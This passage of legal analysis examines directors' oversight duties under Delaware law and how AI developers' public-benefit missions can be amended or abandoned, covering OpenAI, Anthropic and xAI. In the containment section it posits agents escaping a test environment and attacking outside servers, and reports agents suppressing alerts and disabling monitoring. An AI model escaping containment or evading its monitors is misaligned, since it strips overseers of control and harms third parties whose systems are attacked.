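Boards often do not know that their company is breaking the law. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a health care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports violations to them. The Delaware Supreme Court made this part of the duty of loyalty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). That decision also covers directors who have such a system but consciously ignore its warnings.

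Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and for two decades courts dismissed nearly every such claim. Under *Stone*, in a passage that Will quotes, a plaintiff must prove that "the directors knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations", so it is not enough to show that they acted stupidly or that the outcome was terrible.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the claim more realistic. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee, no requirement that managers report on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received worrying test results that were never recorded in the board's minutes. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.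 Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants, but the court held that this did not amount to a system for informing the board.

The Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem and accepted the managers' assurances that the plane was safe. The court let claims proceed that the board had no proper system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored a warning. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

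By contrast, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over cybersecurity in 2022. Hackers had used SolarWinds software to reach thousands of the company's customers, and its stockholders alleged that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for more than two years. The court noted that SolarWinds itself had not broken any law, which made bad faith much harder to infer, and that board committees had at least been responsible for cybersecurity.

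SB 53 weakens the argument, which an AI developer might once have based on the SolarWinds case, that containing its models is an ordinary business risk. The statute requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a board that ignores breaches of the framework is also ignoring violations of law.

### Repeated containment failures

If agents escape from the San Francisco company's test environment three times in a year and attack someone else's servers each time, whether the directors are liable depends on how they responded.

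If containment was never on the board's agenda and no manager had to report an escape, the case looks like *Marchand*. Keeping models under control is surely as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. If the board heard about the first two escapes, accepted an assurance that engineers were handling them, and let the tests continue in order to protect a launch date, the case looks like the one against Boeing's directors. If the board hired outside experts, paused testing for a month, and approved a repair that failed, the directors would win, even if better-informed people had told them to stop testing entirely.

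Boards may also know less than they think. The evaluation nonprofit METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a board knew agents could do this and left the monitor as its only source of information, a stockholder could argue that the directors knew they had no working oversight system. The argument seems fairly good, though no court has considered it.

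At OpenAI, a claim over July 2026 would be difficult. The Safety and Security Committee existed and had delayed models, so it would be hard to allege that there was no system at all, unless the committee's information never reached OpenAI Group's board. A claim over a later attack would be stronger, because after July no director can plausibly deny having been warned. But OpenAI responded in August, and even an inadequate response usually defeats an allegation of bad faith.

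Executives may be easier to hold liable than directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. Vice Chancellor Will later read that decision narrowly, as being about an officer who ignored and undermined the function he ran. A head of research who received reports of three escapes and hid them from the board might still fit that description.

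### Oversight compared with a mission clause

The oversight duty has practical advantages for a plaintiff over the balancing requirement. Section 367 should not apply, because the suit does not enforce balancing. The plaintiff would therefore need only one share of OpenAI Group, owned when the failure happened, instead of $10 billion of stock. A breach of the oversight duty is disloyal by definition, so exculpation doesn't cover it, and the plaintiff has a better chance of showing that asking the board to sue would be futile.

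PBC directors seem to have only a weak defense under section 365(c), which provides that a failure to balance is not bad faith for the purposes of exculpation. Obeying the law is not one of the three interests that directors may trade against one another, and directors who set up no reporting system have not made the informed decision that the safe harbor requires.

The oversight duty requires much less than a mission clause, however. It protects the company from its own misconduct, and any damages go to the company. It is weakest when no statute forbids a dangerous practice, which may then count only as a business risk. The board also meets the duty once it has honestly considered the danger. Unless the original San Francisco directors knew the release was illegal, they satisfied the duty by reading and discussing the testers' report. OpenAI's safety and security clause would at least have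 forbidden them to release the model for the stockholders' sake.

In the failures made public so far, warnings apparently stopped with staff. A mission clause cannot guide directors who never hear about a problem, so the oversight duty is probably the more useful protection against such failures. A mission clause could still help a plaintiff in an oversight case, because directors would find it hard to claim that safety was a side issue if the company's certificate of incorporation commits it to safe AI.

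## How a mission duty can be amended, dropped or left behind

The San Francisco directors can get rid of their duty to the mission without breaching it. They can ask the stockholders to approve deleting the mission from the certificate of incorporation, merging the company into one that has no mission, or reincorporating in a state that requires less of directors. Under Delaware law, a bare majority of the votes can approve any of these changes unless the certificate provides otherwise.

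The internal affairs doctrine applies the law of the state where a company is incorporated at the time, so if a Delaware company becomes a Nevada corporation on 1 June, Nevada law governs what its directors owe from then on. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), on Tripadvisor's move to Nevada, cites an earlier ruling that Delaware law still governs what happened while a company was a Delaware corporation. A stockholder could therefore sue under Delaware law over a model released in March and under Nevada law over one released in September. The court added that if directors complete a deal after a move, Delaware law could also cover the steps they took towards it before the move.

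### The votes needed to leave

Each route begins with the board, which adopts a resolution and puts it to the stockholders.

The simplest way to drop a mission duty is to amend the certificate of incorporation. A company can delete its public benefit and become an ordinary corporation, or remain a public benefit corporation and replace "developing AI safely" with something vaguer. It can also merge, because the surviving company's certificate need not contain the mission. Under section 251 of the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote can approve a merger. Section 266 requires the same majority to convert the company into an entity of another state, which doesn't require a second company.

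Section 271 of the Delaware Code, under *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, lets a company sell substantially all its property with the approval of a majority of the outstanding stock. The seller keeps its mission after such a sale, but that mission does not bind the buyer that acquires the models.

The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required approval by two-thirds of the outstanding stock for any change to a PBC's stated benefit. It required the same vote for a merger that gave stockholders shares in another company, unless that company was a PBC with an identical benefit. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020), which passed the House by 40 votes to 1, reduced the requirement to a majority. For amendments, the change took effect when the governor signed the bill on 16 July 2020. A PBC whose founders had relied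 on the two-thirds rule could therefore lose that protection without a stockholder vote.

Suppose employees and founders who care about the San Francisco company's mission own 40% of the votes. Under the old rule, which required two-thirds, they could have blocked the mission's removal, but now the other 60% is enough to approve it.

Even the old rule protected investors better than missions. When an unlisted company became a PBC, a stockholder who did not support the change could have a court set a fair price for their shares. A stockholder in a PBC that dropped its public benefit had no such right under the section.

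A company can write the two-thirds requirement back into its certificate, since section 102(b)(4) of Delaware's corporate law allows higher voting thresholds. Section 242(b)(4) then requires the same two-thirds vote to remove that requirement. The clause has to cover mergers, conversions and sales as well as amendments, or the directors can avoid the vote by using whichever one it omits.

Directors of a PBC who propose dropping the mission must balance the three interests in making that decision too. The section 365(b) safe harbor will usually protect them. The stockholders who vote on the proposal have no balancing duty. In *Maffei* the Delaware Supreme Court repeated its old rule that stockholders may vote for personal profit, or even from "whim or caprice", as long as they breach no duty owed to other stockholders.

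### When a class of stock gets its own vote

Some companies give the guardians of their mission a special class of stock. Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code gives a class a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares. OpenAI Group therefore could not amend its charter to remove the right of the Foundation's Class N stock to appoint directors unless the Foundation agreed.

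That protection probably does not extend to the mission itself. Fox and Snap amended their certificates to protect officers from some damages claims, and holders of Class A stock in both companies sued to have the amendments declared invalid without a class vote. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in January 2024. According to the law firm Morris James, the court held that the right to sue is not a "power" of a class of stock. A director's duty to consider safety seems even less like a class power, since it benefits every stockholder equally. If a class's only special right is to elect directors, removing the mission would not affect that right.

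Mergers are another gap, because Delaware law does not automatically give preferred stock a separate vote on them, as *VantagePoint* showed. A certificate can grant that vote expressly. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a certificate that gave preferred stockholders a vote on harmful changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". If a mission lock lacks those words, a determined board may be able to use a merger to get around it.

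### Tripadvisor's move to Nevada

*Maffei v. Palkon* is the main authority on how a Delaware court reviews a company's decision to leave the state. Gregory Maffei held 43% of the votes in Liberty TripAdvisor, which held about 21% of Tripadvisor's equity but 56% of its votes. In 2023 the boards of both companies proposed converting them into Nevada corporations. Management told the directors that Nevada generally protected them better from liability and did not impose *Revlon* duties. On the plaintiffs' figures, only 5.4% of Tripadvisor's minority stockholders and 30.4% of Liberty's voted for conversion, but Maffei's and Liberty's votes carried both proposals.

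The Court of Chancery held that entire fairness applied because the insiders would gain protection from lawsuits at the other stockholders' expense. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in February 2025 and applied the business judgment rule. It reasoned that entire fairness requires a material benefit that the insiders do not share with other stockholders, and that protection from unspecified future lawsuits is too speculative to count as one. Directors get similar protection whenever a company adopts an exculpation clause or buys liability insurance, and courts do not treat those decisions as disloyal.

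The timing was crucial because the companies had acted on what the court called a "clear day", with no lawsuit pending or threatened over past conduct and no particular deal in view. The court distinguished cases in which insiders had changed a company's form to escape claims they already faced. In one, *Harris v. Harris* (2023), a merger that moved the company out of state was designed to end the stockholders' right to pursue derivative claims.

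The court also declined to decide whether Delaware's law was worth more to stockholders than Nevada's. It thought judges were poorly equipped to value the differences between legal systems, which include courts and their expertise as well as rules.

This leaves little room for a suit to stop a company with a mission from leaving Delaware. The Tripadvisor plaintiffs at least alleged that insiders were enriching themselves. A stockholder who objects that a move will weaken a safety duty is alleging mainly harm to outsiders, which does not justify entire fairness review. If the San Francisco company moved on a clear day, its directors would very probably win such a suit.

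The directors would face more legal risk if they moved the company out of Delaware just after a stockholder had demanded the minutes of the meeting that approved the early release. They might also face more risk if they moved after planning a release that they thought Delaware law would forbid.

### The same directors in Nevada or Texas

Moving does not have to end the mission, because Nevada and Texas have their own versions of the PBC.

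Nevada's benefit corporation statute, chapter 78B of its Revised Statutes, is based on model legislation that many states have adopted. The model requires directors to consider how a decision affects stockholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment, as well as the company's public benefit. They need not give any of these priority unless the company's articles require it. In practice, this duty to "consider" may differ little from Delaware's duty to "balance", which sounds stronger, because Delaware does not specify how much weight each interest should get.

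The model legislation lets the company, its directors and its stockholders sue over a failure to pursue the benefit, but not the people the benefit is meant to help. It also lets a company name others who may sue. A developer could therefore give a safety charity the right to enforce the mission without giving it billions of dollars of stock, which would be a real advantage over Delaware law. The remedy would normally be a court order, not damages.

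Nevada's general corporate law protects directors more than Delaware's does. Liberty TripAdvisor's management explained to its board that Nevada exempts directors and officers from damages unless a breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. The protection applies automatically and covers some disloyalty as well as carelessness. An oversight claim might be harder to win there, although a board that knowingly ignored illegal conduct should still be liable.

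Texas adopted its PBC statute in 2017 and copied much of Delaware's, including the balancing requirement and the minimum holding for stockholders who want to enforce it. By default, Texas companies need the votes of two-thirds of the shares to amend their certificates, so a mission could be harder to remove there. But in 2025 the state began allowing listed companies to require that stockholders hold up to 3% of the shares to bring a derivative suit. At Anthropic's offering price, 3% is about $45 billion. An oversight claim that a stockholder with one share could bring in Delaware could then be limited to the largest investors.

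The possibility of leaving also affects companies that stay, because a state that fears losing companies has a reason to weaken directors' duties for all of them. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Summary of Recent Changes to Delaware, Nevada, and Texas Corporate Law* (2025) links Delaware's March 2025 amendments to a growing number of departures after court decisions that many saw as unfriendly to business.

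### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is the clearest example of a developer dropping a public benefit. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) shows that X.AI Corp. was formed as a for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that the company's stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", and that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report.

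By May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing a CNBC report based on state records, notes that it did so while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI and criticizing it for departing from its founding mission. Few people noticed the change, and a year later a Fortune (2025) article on OpenAI's restructuring still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen that status.

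In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social media platform, in a $33 billion all-stock deal. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI, which soon afterwards became a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion. *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger* (Philyaw and Curriden, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nevada filings name SpaceX as xAI's "managing member". A managing member runs an LLC, so xAI had apparently stopped being a corporation.

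The public probably lost little protection. The purpose did not mention AI safety, and a company with one dominant owner had few stockholders likely to enforce it. But the episode shows that a benefit corporation's promise offers little protection once its owners no longer want it. The status lasted about 14 months, and the company needed no regulator's consent to end it.

### Why a charity cannot leave its purpose behind

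Unlike xAI, a charity that moves has property already committed to a purpose and no owners who can agree to release it.

If the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group both became Nevada corporations and each then deleted the mission from its certificate, OpenAI Group's models, data centres and cash would belong to an ordinary company. The mission only governed how its directors ran the business and did not attach to the property. The stockholders have the residual claim to that property, and if they agreed to the change, nobody else would have a claim that it must serve humanity.

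The Foundation's stake in the company would still be charitable property. Delaware's attorney general could sue under *Oberly* over a decision the directors made before the move. California could still supervise the Foundation, and could cite the South Dakota Banner case to argue that the Foundation's existing property remained bound to the old purpose. The directors could not release the property from that purpose by a vote, though a court might allow the purpose to change if it had become impossible to carry out.

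Under section 363 of the Delaware Code, a nonprofit nonstock corporation may not merge with a PBC, so OpenAI Group cannot absorb the Foundation and its charitable assets by merger.

This difference explains much of the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring. In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general that the plan proposed at the time would end their power to protect the public as OpenAI's beneficiaries. The final plan preserved some of that power by keeping the Foundation in control, but the power extends to the company's technology only through the Foundation's shares and contracts.

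### Testing the locks

A lock that stops one faction from removing the mission may be useless if everyone with a vote agrees.

| What holds the mission in place | Who can agree to release it | Who could still object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's mission and safety and security clause | The company's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's consent | The attorneys general, by suing the Foundation's directors |
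| The Foundation's Class N stock | The Foundation | The attorneys general |
| The Safety and Security Committee's approval right | The Foundation and OpenAI Group, who signed the contract | The attorneys general |
| The Foundation's charitable purpose | Nobody by vote alone | The attorneys general |
| Anthropic's public benefit | The board and a majority of the votes | A stockholder with a claim of self-dealing |
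| Anthropic's Class T stock | The trustees, or stockholders if they can use the failsafe | The few parties who can enforce the trust |

OpenAI's arrangement is likely to be tested when the company goes public. Not For Private Gain reports that an offering is planned for 2027 or sooner, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive it. If banks advised that investors would pay more without the safety and security clause, OpenAI Group's directors could propose deleting it, with the stockholders' approval and the Foundation's consent. The Foundation's consent might not be difficult to get, because the two boards overlap so much.

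OpenAI might argue that it did not have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, because deleting the clause did not change the mission. If the attorney general asked a court to stop the Foundation from consenting, the case would be fairly strong, because the loss of a clause is easy to prove. If both attorneys general accepted the change, it would very probably stand. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI can't easily discard its arrangement because it began as a regulated nonprofit. That is right, but the arrangement's strength therefore depends on two elected officials' willingness to enforce it.

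Reincorporating in Nevada might not trigger California's notice requirement. The four changes that require notice include moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California, but not changing its state of incorporation. If OpenAI Group converted to a Nevada corporation, stayed in San Francisco and kept every word about the mission and the Class N stock, it could argue that none of the four changes had happened, even though its directors would then owe duties under Nevada law instead of Delaware law. Delaware's attorney general should still learn of the move under the separate promise of advance notice of significant governance changes.

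At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share apparently carries enough votes to approve an amendment deleting the public benefit. Amazon and Google would get a vote only if the amendment harmed their stock's special rights. The trustees cannot veto it, and under the reasoning of the Fox and Snap decision, their Class T stock would probably get no separate vote either.

The trustees' main protection is that the board must propose the amendment before the stockholders can vote on it. With all seven seats filled, the three directors whom the founders can elect would need the vote of one of the Trust's four directors to propose it. If one agreed, the trustees could replace that director, and a new majority could probably withdraw the proposal before the stockholders voted. Anthropic is listed, so it would have to tell its stockholders about the proposal in advance, which should give the trustees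 a few weeks to act.

If the trustees agreed with the founders, an amendment would remove the public benefit. A stockholder could challenge the amendment if it gave the founders something that other investors did not get, but higher profits for all investors would not be grounds for a challenge.
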